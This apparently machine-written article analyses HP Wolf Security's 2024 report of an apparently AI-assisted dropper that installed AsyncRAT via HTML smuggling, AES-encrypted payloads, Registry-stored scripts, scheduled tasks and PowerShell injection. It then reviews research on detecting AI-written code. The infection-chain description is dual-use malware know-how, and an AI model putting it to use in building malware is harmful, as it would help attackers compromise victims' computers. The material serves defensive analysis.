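# HP Wolf Security's 2024 discovery of an apparently AI-written malware dropper

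## The June 2024 phishing attack and how it installed AsyncRAT

In early June 2024, security software made by the computer company HP isolated an email attachment, a web page in French that posed as an invoice. Opening it and following its instructions would have installed AsyncRAT, a freely available program for controlling other people's computers. HP's security business, HP Wolf Security, published its analysis on 24 September 2024 and judged it "highly likely" that the attacker had used generative AI to write the scripts that installed AsyncRAT. Attackers had been using generative AI for some time to write convincing phishing messages, but the researchers noted in HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) that there was limited evidence of attackers using it to write malicious code in real attacks. The discovery therefore drew attention well beyond HP's customers.

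Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a file or hand over a password. The payload is the malware the attacker ultimately wants to run. In this case it was AsyncRAT, a remote access trojan (RAT), which lets an attacker control and watch a victim's computer. A dropper is a program or script that places the payload on a computer and starts it. The infection chain is the sequence of files and scripts that leads from the first click to the running payload. HP's claim about AI concerns the dropper, not AsyncRAT, which had been public since 2019.

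### How HP obtained the attachment

HP's Sure Click opens every risky file inside a micro-virtual machine (micro-VM), a small, disposable copy of Windows that runs separately from the real one, without first trying to decide whether the file is dangerous. In *From x86-64 to ARM*, Holland (2025) interviewed HP engineer Kris Uchronski about how this works. Sure Click first starts one complete Windows virtual machine, loads common programs such as Word or Chrome into its memory, and suspends it. When the user opens a document or link, Sure Click clones the suspended machine and copies memory and disk data only where the clone changes them, so the clone is ready in a fraction of a second. The processor, not Windows, enforces the boundary around the clone, so a flaw in Windows is not enough to let malware escape.

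While the file is open, Sure Click records suspicious actions inside the micro-VM. Once the user has finished, it deletes the micro-VM along with any malware in it. The recordings go to HP's cloud service, where analysts and automated tools examine them, according to HP Wolf Security's 2022 technology brief, *Endpoint Isolation*. Data that security software sends back from customers' machines is called telemetry. The telemetry behind the September report covered April to June 2024 and came from customers who had agreed to share it, according to HP's press release (HP, 2024).

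Because Sure Click runs on the user's own machine, HP sees attacks that earlier defences have missed. At least 12% of the email threats it caught that quarter had already passed one or more email gateway scanners, though HP did not specify whether the French invoice was among them. But HP sees only what reaches its own consenting customers, so its telemetry is a poor guide to how widely an attacker has sent a given message.

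### From the invoice to the ZIP archive

The attack began with an email that presented its attachment as an invoice, which many people expect to open at work. Email was the most common source of threats that quarter, accounting for 61% of those HP caught. The attachment was an HTML file, the format used for web pages. When the recipient opened it, the browser asked for a password, which the recipient was supposed to find in the email.

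The page with the password box used HTML smuggling, a technique that hides a malicious file inside a web page so that the victim's own browser assembles it. Microsoft (2021) described how this works three years before HP's discovery. The attacker encodes the file as data in the page. Code in JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, loads the data into a "Blob", a browser container for raw file contents. The page then uses a standard HTML download feature to save the file to the user's disk. Web developers routinely use both features for legitimate purposes.

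HTML smuggling helps attackers evade email gateways and web proxies, which often check only for suspicious attachment types, such as programs, ZIP archives or Word documents, or for known patterns in network traffic. Only a web page and some JavaScript pass through these filters, and the dangerous file is then created on the victim's machine. Companies cannot easily block the technique, because blocking JavaScript would also break legitimate pages that their staff need. Using HTML smuggling to deliver AsyncRAT was not new in 2024, as security researchers were already seeing such campaigns by the summer of 2021.

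The encryption method was less common. In most attacks of this kind, the page contains an encrypted archive, which the victim unlocks after the browser has saved it. HP had described that pattern in its report on the third quarter of 2022. According to eSecurity Planet's summary, fake online document viewers told victims to open an encrypted ZIP file and gave the password on the web page. The sender of the French invoice instead encrypted the hidden file within the page's JavaScript, using AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher), and left the password out of the page. A scanner that had only the attachment could therefore neither read the hidden file nor find the password.

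HP's researchers faced the same obstacle, because they had the attachment but not the body of the email, which contained the password. This also suggests that the recording from the micro-VM did not contain the unlocked file, perhaps because the recipient never typed in the password, though HP did not address the point. The researchers found that the attacker had implemented AES correctly, so they could not decrypt the file without the password. They worked out from clues in the code that the hidden file must be a ZIP archive, and they assumed that a password meant for ordinary recipients would not be very complex. They then tried candidate passwords by brute force and found the right one in what they called a reasonable amount of time.

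A simple password keeps the number of candidates in the search manageable. Knowing the file type makes it possible to recognise the right password, because it produces the fixed markings of a ZIP archive, while a wrong one produces meaningless data. HP did not publish the password or how long the search took.

SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild* conflicts with this account. It quotes Patrick Schläpfer, a principal threat researcher at HP, as saying that the attacker put the AES decryption key in the attachment's JavaScript. If the key had been there, HP could have read it and would not have needed brute force. Schläpfer may have meant the decryption routine, which had to be in the page for the browser to use it. The written report is more detailed and internally consistent, so it is the better source here.

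### From the VBScript to AsyncRAT

The unlocked archive contained a file in VBScript, an old scripting language that Windows can run directly. The victim had to open the attachment, enter the password and run the script, but the remaining stages needed nothing more from the victim. HP Wolf Security described what each of these stages did, in order, and labelled most of them with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It mostly did not explain why an attacker would want each stage, so the reasons given below are the usual ones for these techniques.

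The VBScript first wrote several values to the Windows Registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings. These values contained material for later stages of the attack, including another complete script. Storing code in the Registry keeps it out of ordinary files, which many scanners check first.

It also placed a JavaScript file in the user's folder, where programs can normally write without administrator rights. Unlike the JavaScript in the web page, this file ran in Windows, outside the browser. A scheduled task, which Windows runs at a set time or after a set event, then launched the file. Windows itself therefore appeared to start the next stage, which hid the link to the script the victim had opened. Attackers also use scheduled tasks to restart malware after a reboot, but HP did not state whether this one did so.

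The JavaScript file read the first of the stored values from the Registry. This value was a script for PowerShell, the command tool that administrators use to manage Windows machines. The file then started a new PowerShell process and injected the script into it. Practically every Windows computer has PowerShell, and it has many legitimate uses, so a running PowerShell process is not suspicious in itself.

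The PowerShell script used the remaining Registry values to run two executables, which are compiled programs rather than readable scripts. These injected AsyncRAT into the memory of a legitimate running program and started it there, so the malware's activity appeared under that program's name. A user who checked the list of running programs would probably have seen nothing unusual.

HP describes no download at any of these stages, so the payload seems to have been in the attachment from the start. SecurityWeek also reported that the attachment contained AsyncRAT. Consistent with this, Alex Holland, who leads HP's threat research jointly with Schläpfer, told SecurityWeek that the attacker had no infrastructure beyond one server for controlling the infected machines. Because an attack of this design needs no website to host its files, defenders have no such site to block.

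### AsyncRAT

AsyncRAT, the program the attack ultimately installed, is among the most common remote access trojans. A user named NYAN CAT released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019, according to the security company ESET (2025). It can log keystrokes, capture the screen and steal login credentials, and others can extend it with plug-ins. Because its source code is open, anyone can copy and alter it. ESET mapped a large family of derived versions, including widely deployed ones such as DcRat and VenomRAT and others that began as jokes but were still used in real attacks.

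In CyberScoop's *AsyncRAT seeds family of more than 30 remote access trojans*, ESET malware researcher Nikola Knežević said that in the year to July 2025 the company had detected activity consistent with tens of thousands of infected machines associated with AsyncRAT and its variants. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, listed AsyncRAT and the similar Quasar RAT as the top remote access tools of 2024.

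The presence of AsyncRAT therefore gives almost no information about who was behind the French invoice. HP's researchers observed that, because a capable payload was available for free, the attacker only needed to develop a way to deliver and install it. HP believes the attacker used AI in that work.

### What was unusual, and what HP did not publish

Most of the attack was routine, with a common lure, a free payload and HTML smuggling, which criminals had used for years. Holland told SecurityWeek that it was "a low grade attack". Two features stood out. The first was the encryption inside the page, which Schläpfer gave as the main reason his team took a closer look. The second, which the team found only after breaking that encryption, was that the VBScript and JavaScript were fully readable. Malware writers normally obfuscate their code, rewriting it to make it hard for people and scanners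 to read, but this attacker had not, and had left comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores) throughout. HP's case for AI authorship starts from this readable, commented code.

The page's encryption hid the scripts from email filters, even though the scripts themselves were not obfuscated. Their code became readable only later, to security software on the victim's own machine or to an analyst who had the password.

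HP published little about the reach of the attack. Its press release called it a campaign targeting French speakers, while the report describes one attachment. Neither document gives the number of recipients or victims, names the organisations or countries affected, or identifies the attacker. HP reported no successful infection, and Sure Click is designed to prevent the copy it caught from doing harm. It is unknown whether the same file reached people without such protection.

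HP also published few technical details about the malware. The report reproduces an excerpt of the VBScript and none of the JavaScript file. Neither the report, its accompanying web page (HP Wolf Security, 2024), nor the press release lists file hashes, the short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that let other researchers find the same sample in malware collections. HP refers readers to its GitHub repository, where the team regularly posts technical indicators for its investigations, but it points to no entry for this attack, and it is unclear whether one exists. Without a hash or the complete scripts, outside researchers cannot easily confirm that they have the same malware or check how much of the remaining code is commented in the same style as the excerpt.

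## Why HP concluded that AI had written the scripts

HP had no direct evidence of AI use, such as a prompt log (a record of what a user asked an AI tool and what it answered), so it inferred AI authorship from the style of the code. Besides the comments and the lack of obfuscation, HP Wolf Security cited the scripts' structure and choice of names. In its press release, HP added that the function names and variables were in the "native language", which was French. Some of these clues are much stronger than others.

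### The four clues

The missing obfuscation surprised the researchers, but it is weak evidence by itself. Obfuscation is usually a separate step, often done with a ready-made tool after the script works, so an attacker can apply it or skip it whether a person or AI wrote the script. A beginner may not know how to do it, and the sender of the French invoice had less need for it because the encrypted web page already hid the scripts from email filters.

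The main evidence is the scripts' comments, which HP Wolf Security said described "what each line does – even for simple functions". The same passage also mentions comments for each function, and Patrick Schläpfer of HP told SecurityWeek that "every important command was commented". These accounts differ on how much of the code was commented, and outsiders cannot tell which is right from the excerpt HP published. Experienced programmers tend to explain only the odd or difficult parts of their code, while chatbots often explain everything because the person asking may not know the language. Comments that restate simple lines are therefore more typical of a chatbot than of a professional, although students and teachers write them too.

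HP argued that genuine comments are rare in malware because attackers want their code to be hard to understand. But obfuscation often strips comments out, so analysts seldom see what the author originally wrote. This may be largely why comments are rare in the malware that reaches victims. The better comparison is with human-written scripts sent out without obfuscation. Comments could be much more common in those, and HP gave no figure for them. Attackers also add meaningless comments on purpose. In its June 2026 report, HP Wolf Security described a script padded with comments, probably to hinder scanners and slow down analysts.

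The scripts' regular structure adds little to the case for AI authorship. Schläpfer called the VBScript "neatly structured", but HP did not explain further what was regular about it. Programming courses teach tidy structure, and many code editors produce it automatically. It also tends to accompany the other clues, because someone careful enough to comment every function will probably also lay out the code well and choose clear names. An analyst therefore cannot treat each clue as independent evidence.

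The French comments and names are better evidence that someone worked on the scripts in French than that a machine wrote them. Malware writers do not generally choose French, as SecurityWeek pointed out, and many programmers who speak other languages at work still use English names in their code. An LLM will often reply to a request in French with French comments and names, but a French-speaking beginner might well write the same. The attacker did not expect victims to read the code, so the French served no purpose in the deception.

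### How "highly likely" became a fact

HP Wolf Security wrote that AI authorship was "highly likely" but gave no percentage. Its press release was slightly more cautious in places, using "believed to have been written with the help of GenAI" in the summary and "likely" in a picture caption. The release's title made a stronger claim, that HP had uncovered "Evidence of Attackers Using AI to Generate Malware".

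Much of the press coverage left out the uncertainty. SecurityWeek's headline was "AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild", although Kevin Townsend acknowledged in the article that HP did not have absolute proof. BetaNews' headline, "Attackers use GenAI to write malicious code", was also unqualified, but the text kept HP's word "believed". Security Affairs reported that HP had discovered malware "generated by generative artificial intelligence services". SC Media called the dropper AI-generated but a few lines later wrote of the "likelihood" that AI had played a part.

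Except for the text of the BetaNews article, these versions also omitted the phrase "with the help of", which matters as much as the degree of confidence. HP's phrase covers a script that a person wrote before asking a chatbot to fix one error, as well as a script copied from a chatbot's answer to a single request, while "AI-generated" describes only the second.

### HP's reproduction test

As a check, HP's researchers asked their own generative AI tool to produce a script, and the result had very similar structure and comments. Townsend described this check in SecurityWeek, but HP Wolf Security left it out of its written report. He wrote that it was "not absolute proof" but that the researchers were confident in their conclusion. He did not give the model, the prompts or the number of attempts. Those details matter because a prompt that asks for a well-commented script will usually produce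 one.

Even a perfect match would show only that an AI could write such code. To justify its conclusion, HP also needed to show that a person rarely would. It could have checked this by counting how often the same clues appear in malicious scripts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wrote nearly all of those scripts, so the count would have given a rough rate of false alarms.

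Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that rate. The rule combines how common AI authorship was to begin with (the prior) with how often the clues appear in AI-written and in human-written scripts. The result, called the posterior, is the probability of AI authorship once an analyst has seen the clues:

P(AI | clues) = P(clues | AI) × P(AI) ÷ [P(clues | AI) × P(AI) + P(clues | human) × P(human)]

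The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 malicious scripts, a prior of 10%, and that 50 of those 100 show the clues. If 2% of the 900 human-written scripts also show them, that adds 18, and the probability that a script with the clues came from an AI is 50 out of 68, or about 74%. If 5% of the human-written scripts show them, that adds 45 instead, and the probability falls to 50 out of 95, or about 53%.

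A reproduction test can only help estimate the share of AI-written scripts that show the clues, which was assumed to be half. Raising that share to 100% would lift the two results to about 85% and 69%. To reach 95% with the original assumptions, the clues would have to appear in only about 3 of every 1,000 human-written scripts. They may be that rare, and HP's analysts have read many malicious scripts, so their impression that such comments are rare deserves some weight. But HP did not publish how often the clues appear in human-written scripts, so readers cannot tell whether "highly likely" rests on a false alarm rate of 0.3% or 5%.

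### Other ways the scripts could have come about

A person may have written the comments. Beginners use comments to keep track of their own code, and people who sell scripts use them to show buyers what to change. HP later considered the second explanation for another script. Reutsky (2026), in *HP Wolf Security Report Finds Attackers More Industrious Than Ever*, summarised a campaign from HP's March 2026 report that used a heavily commented PowerShell script with no obfuscation, much like the 2024 scripts. The script's structure suggested that the attacker had either bought it with built-in instructions or generated it with AI. HP's 2024 report did not discuss whether the attacker might have bought the scripts. HP's publicity for the 2026 report, which Digital Reviews published, also left out that possibility and presented AI generation as fact.

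The attacker could also have copied code from tutorials, which commonly explain line by line how to do ordinary administrative jobs such as writing to the Registry, scheduling a task and starting PowerShell. But pieces from several tutorials would probably differ in style, and the comments HP found were consistent. Copying could explain parts of the scripts, but it is a less convincing explanation for the scripts as a whole.

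Another possibility is that the attacker bought or copied the scripts from someone who had used AI. HP would then be right that AI wrote the scripts but wrong that this attacker had used it to write them. This affects the lesson HP drew from the case. Schläpfer said in the press release that AI allows "novices without coding skills" to write scripts and develop infection chains. A novice who buys a finished script has done neither, and could have bought one before chatbots existed.

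Finally, the attacker may have used AI only to rewrite, translate or annotate an existing script. Someone with a working script in English could have asked a chatbot to explain it in French, then sent out the annotated version. That would explain the comments, the names and the use of French. HP's phrase "with the help of" covers this case, but the AI would have added almost nothing to what the malware could do.

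SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend suggested that the attacker was a newcomer who did not think to remove the comments. This is plausible, and it fits the view of HP's Alex Holland that the attack was low grade. But a newcomer writing by hand might also leave the code plain and commented, so inexperience is weak evidence that AI wrote it. Townsend also asked whether AI had helped with the page's encryption, which was free of mistakes. That question remains open, because HP's stated judgement concerned the VBScript and JavaScript that installed AsyncRAT.

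### Why the method misses careful attackers

HP's method works only if attackers leave the comments in. They can delete the comments in seconds or ask the chatbot to omit them. Townsend wrote that without the comments, it would be almost impossible to tell whether AI had written the script. He thought more experienced attackers were probably already using AI without leaving such clues, but said this was largely undetectable.

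A later case supports him. In January 2026 the security company Check Point exposed VoidLink, an advanced malware framework for Linux. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the code was so well engineered that analysts first thought a coordinated team had spent several months on it. They discovered the AI's role only through internal planning files that the developer accidentally exposed, which showed that one person had directed an AI coding tool to write more than 88,000 lines in under a week.

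The number of commented scripts that security companies find therefore cannot measure how common AI use is. The count misses attackers who use AI but delete the comments, and it may include people who wrote their own comments. A rise in the count could mean that more attackers use AI, that more of those who use it are careless, or that analysts are looking harder.

### Proofpoint and Symantec reached similar conclusions first

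The security company Proofpoint had published a very similar case in April 2024, about two months before HP isolated the French invoice. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described a campaign by TA547, its name for a financially motivated group that it believes sells access to victims' networks. The group sent fake invoices in the name of the German retailer Metro to dozens of organisations in Germany. A Windows shortcut in a password-protected ZIP file led to a PowerShell script, which loaded an information stealer called Rhadamanthys into memory.

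Proofpoint found a grammatically correct and "hyper specific" comment above each component of that script. It considered this unusual for legitimate programmers as well as criminals, a stronger claim than HP's, which was only about malware. Proofpoint could see the comments only after deobfuscating the script. Some forms of obfuscation, such as encoding a whole script as a block of text, preserve its comments, so an attacker can obfuscate a script and still leave this clue.

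Proofpoint drew a more cautious conclusion than HP. It suggested that TA547 had used an LLM to write or rewrite the script, or had copied it from a source that had used one, and acknowledged that such origins are difficult to confirm. It also noted that the suspected AI involvement had not changed what the malware did or how well it worked.

In July 2024, another security company, Symantec, published *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI*, which covered several phishing campaigns, including one with a PowerShell script that led to Rhadamanthys and a backdoor called CleanUpLoader. The clues to AI authorship were neat formatting and single-line comments with "highly accurate grammar". Symantec then obtained similar code from ChatGPT with a series of simple prompts and published a picture of the result. This test had the same gap as HP's, but Symantec documented it better. Symantec also listed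 file hashes, which HP's report did not. For an HTML page in a different campaign, Symantec cited the "characteristic features" of LLM output without saying in the text what they were.

HP's statement in September that there had been "limited evidence" of AI-written malicious code was therefore fair, but accounts that call its discovery the first are wrong. The agreement between the three companies adds less support than it might seem to, because all three assumed that people seldom write such comments in malware, and none published a count to back this up.

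### How later investigators extended the clues

In January 2025, HP applied the same reasoning to a campaign that used HTML smuggling to deliver XWorm, another remote access trojan. HP was more tentative this time, writing in *Hiding in Plain Site* (2025) that the code "may have been written with the help of GenAI". One clue, as in the AsyncRAT case, was a line-by-line description in the code. A new clue was the look of the web page that victims saw. Mynavi News (2025) reproduced HP's side-by-side comparison of the attackers' page and a download page that HP's researchers had generated with ChatGPT-4o.

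A visual match is limited evidence of AI authorship because download pages resemble one another. Designers reuse the same templates, and LLMs learn from those pages. HP did not report comparing the lure with pages that people had designed. HP Wolf Security nevertheless wrote in the web version of its January report that the campaign showed a rise in AI-assisted malware development, but a second suspected case is not enough to establish a rise.

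By 2026, HP was also treating emojis as a sign of AI authorship. In June of that year, it described a Python script that was disguised as a tool for finding lost cryptocurrency wallets but stole passwords and wallet files. HP judged from the script's structure, naming patterns and many emojis that someone had probably "vibe-coded" it, or described the program to an AI and accepted the code with little review. HP said the code was consistent with AI having "produced or heavily modified" it, which allowed for a possibility HP had not spelled out in 2024, that AI had modified existing code.

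Some of the evidence the security company Huntress published in July 2026 was of a different kind. Its *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* examined a PowerShell script from a break-in on 3 June. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and within minutes ran the script to map the victim's Active Directory, the Windows system that tracks an organisation's users and computers. Huntress rebuilt the script from Windows logs that record PowerShell code.

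The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which Huntress took as a sign that the intruder had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code worked. The script also contained an example server name that the intruder had never replaced with a real one. It tried five ways of finding the domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory, whereas Huntress would expect a person to choose one or two. It also printed its progress in several colours and produced a polished HTML report on the stolen data, although a thief would have little use for such formatting.

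Huntress called the script "undeniably AI-generated". The title and the unused server name are better evidence than tidy comments, because they may be left over from prompting rather than matters of style. Neither is conclusive, since people who share scripts online also promise that they are fixed and fully working, and tutorials are full of example names. Together they make AI authorship very probable, but "undeniably" is too strong without a record of the chat.

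The prior had also risen by then, because AI coding tools were far more common in 2026 than in early 2024. If the invented prior in the earlier example rises from 10% to 50%, and 5% of human-written scripts still show the clues, the posterior rises from about 53% to about 91%. An analyst could therefore be right to be more confident that AI wrote a script from 2026 than a similar one from 2024, even without better evidence from the code.

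In an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, said that one sign of AI use in malicious scripts is comments that describe each function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. She cautioned that not all code with these features comes from an AI. She still finds example code from the internet in malware, recognisable by placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass". Such names suggest that the attacker did not write the code, but the attacker could have copied it by hand or received it from an LLM. The server name in the Huntress script could likewise have come from either source.

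Kaye also pointed out that compiling code into an executable removes its comments. An analyst examining a compiled program has to rely on what survives, such as log messages that are uniformly structured and well spelled, or that contain emojis. Obfuscation makes this even harder. HP's main clue therefore works for scripts but not for compiled malware, and it could not have revealed whether AI had helped write the two executables in the infection chain behind the French invoice.

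## What controlled studies say about recognising AI-written code

HP's researchers judged the scripts mainly by reading them. Academic researchers instead collect code whose origin they already know and count how often a program identifies that origin correctly. Deciding who or what wrote a piece of code is called authorship attribution, and doing so by measuring features of coding style is called code stylometry.

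### How code stylometry works

Researchers gather many programs, label each with its author, and convert each into numbers, called features, that describe its style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds. Layout features record indentation, spacing and bracket position. Naming features include the average length of names and how the programmer joins words in them. Comment features cover the number, length and position of comments. Structural features come from the syntax tree, which maps how a program's statements nest and stays the same when someone renames a variable or changes the spacing.

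Next, the researchers train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with which author, and test it on code they held back from training. Many recent classifiers don't need a hand-made list of features. They start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text or code, and learn which patterns matter from the labelled programs. This usually makes them more accurate but harder to explain.

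The technique is older than LLMs. Bisztray and colleagues report that a 2015 system from Caliskan-Islam's team was 92% accurate at identifying which of 1,600 human programmers had written a piece of code, but that deliberate edits to the code later fooled that system and a newer one in 99% of attempts.

HP asked whether a person or an LLM wrote the scripts. Some of the best-known studies instead use only LLM-written code and test whether a classifier can identify which LLM wrote it. These classifiers have no category for human authors, so they would assign even a handwritten script to one of the LLMs. High accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that a classifier can recognise AI-written code.

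### Telling one LLM's code from another's

Bisztray and colleagues studied programs in C, a language common in operating systems and devices. They wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given size, and varied the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight LLMs attempted every task, producing 32,000 programs. The researchers trained their classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest. Their best classifier, adapted from a code model called CodeT5, distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among five LLMs from different companies, it was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

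The team also tested some of the other classifiers on code without comments. The accuracy of one based on BERT, a general-purpose language model, fell from 94.8% to 91.6% with two LLMs and from 92.7% to 85.5% with five. Comments were the most informative single clue in the five-way test, but removing them left most of the accuracy intact.

Each template appeared about 13 times per LLM, so the test programs probably resembled some of the training programs. As a check, the researchers tried entirely new prompts, and the classifier still identified GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with near-total confidence. They did not test LLMs missing from the training data, or code whose author had tried to disguise its style.

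Several of the same researchers then studied JavaScript, one of the two languages in HP's case. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) gave 250 programming tasks to 20 LLMs, ten times each, and collected 50,000 working programs. Their best classifier distinguished five closely related OpenAI models with 95.8% accuracy. For ten LLMs and for all 20, the paper's summary gives accuracies of 94.6% and 88.5%, while its detailed results show 93.6% and 86.0%. The lower figures probably come from a faster, less precise training run, which the researchers found reduced accuracy by one to three percentage points.

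Tihanyi and colleagues then used a tool to replace the names in each program with short, meaningless ones, and accuracy fell to 90.0% for the five OpenAI models and 83.6% for all 20 LLMs. Results were nearly identical for a version without comments, spacing or other formatting. When the team obfuscated the code and then partly restored it, as a malware analyst might, accuracy was 89.9% for the five models and 79.9% for all 20. One reason accuracy stayed this high is that each LLM has habits in how it passes values from one variable to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, programs by the same LLM had an average similarity of 0.40 in this respect, compared with 0.19 for programs by different LLMs.

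All these programs were web server software in modern JavaScript. The JavaScript file HP found ran directly in Windows, whose built-in script engine supports a much older form of the language. The classifier also could only choose among LLMs it had been trained on. Neither team included human-written code, so their results show that LLMs have persistent styles, but not how often people write in similar styles.

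### Telling AI code from human code

People are poor at recognising AI-written code without help. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which programmers distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code correctly about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They wrongly attributed 42% of the human-written samples to ChatGPT. HP's analysts had more information, because they knew what malware normally looks like and the dropper's code was unusually heavily commented. Even so, the experiment is a reason to prefer measurements to an expert's impression.

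Trained detectors can do far better on familiar material. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a detection contest, describes a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.42% of human-written samples in its validation data. Its macro F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to human and AI code, was 0.994 out of 1.

Detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar code. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, assembled two million samples from people and 77 LLMs in nine programming languages. For the human-versus-AI test, they trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithm problems. Average macro F1 was 0.63 on new samples of the same kind and 0.42 on the same kind of problem in other languages, including JavaScript. It fell to 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software, even in the training languages. Random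 guessing scored 0.46 over the whole test.

The purpose of the code therefore mattered more than its language. Orel and colleagues point out that research code often has extensive explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithm problems have few. A detector trained on algorithm solutions may mistake a well-documented human program for AI output. Every detector they tested wrongly flagged certain human-written samples. The researchers read these samples and found no consistent signs of AI style, such as verbose comments.

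Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, obtained better results with recent LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. For each token, a word or fragment of code, their detector compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to it:

score = log P(token | AI-trained copy) − log P(token | human-trained copy)

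A positive score means the token was more predictable to the AI-trained copy. The detector averages a file's scores and flags the file if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human-written files, then measured how many AI-written files it flagged.

The detector caught between 74% and 80% of files written entirely by an LLM. It caught far fewer mixed files: 31% of those in which an LLM had reorganised human code, 12% of those in which an LLM had completed a human's opening, and 6% of those in which an LLM had filled gaps in the middle. Its average across all six conditions was 47.1%. Orel and colleagues' best detector labelled 58% of mixed samples as entirely AI-written. This matters for HP's phrase "with the help of GenAI", because a detector may miss light help or mistake partial help for full authorship.

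Xu and colleagues also ran the detector on 19,445 files from code collections created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. It wrongly flagged 0.60% of them as AI-written, and 0.86% of the JavaScript files. The low rate contrasts with the failures in *AICD Bench*, perhaps because the training files came from public code collections much like those in the test.

Detectors can sometimes recognise code from LLMs they were not trained on. Xu and colleagues' detector caught 80% of files by four such LLMs, about the same share as for the LLMs it had trained on. But *MultiAIGCD* (2025), which repeated the training with a different LLM left out each time, reports widely varying results. Detectors did best on code from GPT-4o and worst on code from Llama and o3-mini.

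### Removing comments and rewriting code

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing SecurityWeek's statement that AI authorship is almost impossible to judge without comments. When they removed comments from the evidence their detector used, its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.802. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI file a higher score than a random human file, so guessing would give 0.5. For files that an LLM had written in full, the published averages imply a fall from about 0.97 to 0.92.

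But at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of AI files the detector caught fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Using only the comments, it caught 22.9%. Comments apparently supply much of the evidence in the clearest cases, which are the ones that matter when an analyst wants to avoid false accusations.

Other researchers have also detected AI-written code that has no comments. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) describes a method that takes into account the code's apparent purpose. On short Python exercises without comments, it averaged about 94 out of 100, while a simpler measure of how predictable the code was averaged 71. *LLMSniffer* (2026) describes a detector that deletes comments so that it learns from the code's structure instead of superficial habits.

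SecurityWeek's statement is therefore too strong for a trained detector working on familiar kinds of code. It is more accurate for an analyst who only reads the script, because the programmers in the 2024 experiment did no better than chance.

HP's use of comments as a sign of AI authorship also has some support. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) treats the density of comments, and of verbs within them, as signs of AI authorship. A separate rule in the same contest entry flags samples with an unusually high proportion of text-like content. On labelled examples, it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human-written code but caught just 10.3% of AI-written code. An extreme amount of explanation can thus be strong evidence of AI authorship, but its absence is little evidence that a human wrote the code.

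Some changes to AI-written code make it harder to detect than others. When Xu and colleagues removed indentation, blank lines and other formatting, their detector's average AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.802, so it did not depend mainly on layout. Paraphrasing the code with another LLM may hinder detection more. Bisztray and colleagues report that this lowered detectors' F1 from 0.95 to 0.65 on CodeMirage, an earlier collection of test code, although Orel and colleagues note that the best detectors there stayed above 0.80.

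### Applying the results to HP's scripts

None of these experiments reproduces HP's case. The test code was programming exercises, web software and files from public collections, not malware of known authorship. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) applied two AI detectors to the source code of real Android malware and found apparent traces of LLM use, but nobody knows who wrote those samples, so the results cannot show how often the detectors were right. Malware authors may well differ from other programmers in the habits that detectors measure.

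VBScript is not among the nine languages in *AICD Bench* or the languages for which Xu and colleagues list results. JavaScript is in both, but *Droid* (2025), on which *AICD Bench* builds, found AI-written JavaScript particularly hard to detect. Orel and colleagues filtered out samples whose documentation was not in English, so their results provide little evidence about code with French comments and names.

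The age of the LLMs tested is a smaller problem. Xu and colleagues used models from long after the June 2024 attack, but other researchers tested models available at the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. However, styles differ between models, and HP did not name the model it suspected.

The probability that a flagged script is AI-written also depends on the prior, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. With that example's invented prior of 10%, a flag from the detector that Xu and colleagues built would imply an 84% probability of AI authorship for a script with comments and 70% for one without. Both figures assume that the false positive rate stays at 1% among malicious scripts. If the rate were 5%, and the detector still caught 21.4% of AI-written scripts without comments, the 70% would fall to 32%.

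## Whether AI makes malware easier to produce

HP said the French invoice case showed how generative AI was "accelerating attacks and lowering the bar" for criminals who want to infect computers.

AI may let novices do what they previously could not, help people who already write malware work faster, or make attacks succeed more often. Showing that it helps novices requires knowing what the attacker could have done without it. Showing that it speeds up work requires dates, and showing that it makes attacks more successful requires infection rates from before and after AI use. HP's 2024 report contains none of this information.

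### How much skill the French invoice required

Alex Holland described the attack as low grade, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI makes malware easier for novices to produce. He told SecurityWeek that even the HTML smuggling took no programming expertise. If so, the attack required little skill even without AI, and AI cannot have made it much easier.

But HP Wolf Security also found that the attacker had implemented the encryption without mistakes, and the infection chain had several stages that each had to start the next one correctly. A beginner writing this from scratch would probably have got stuck somewhere. AI could make a real difference to whether beginners can carry out attacks like this, which are simple by professional standards but still too hard for them alone.

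Neither feature reveals much about this attacker. Web browsers and free code libraries include AES, so correct encryption may take only a few copied lines. The attacker may also have bought the scripts. HP did not report what the attacker had done before or how long the work took. The case is equally consistent with a novice who could not have built the chain alone and a competent programmer who wanted to save time.

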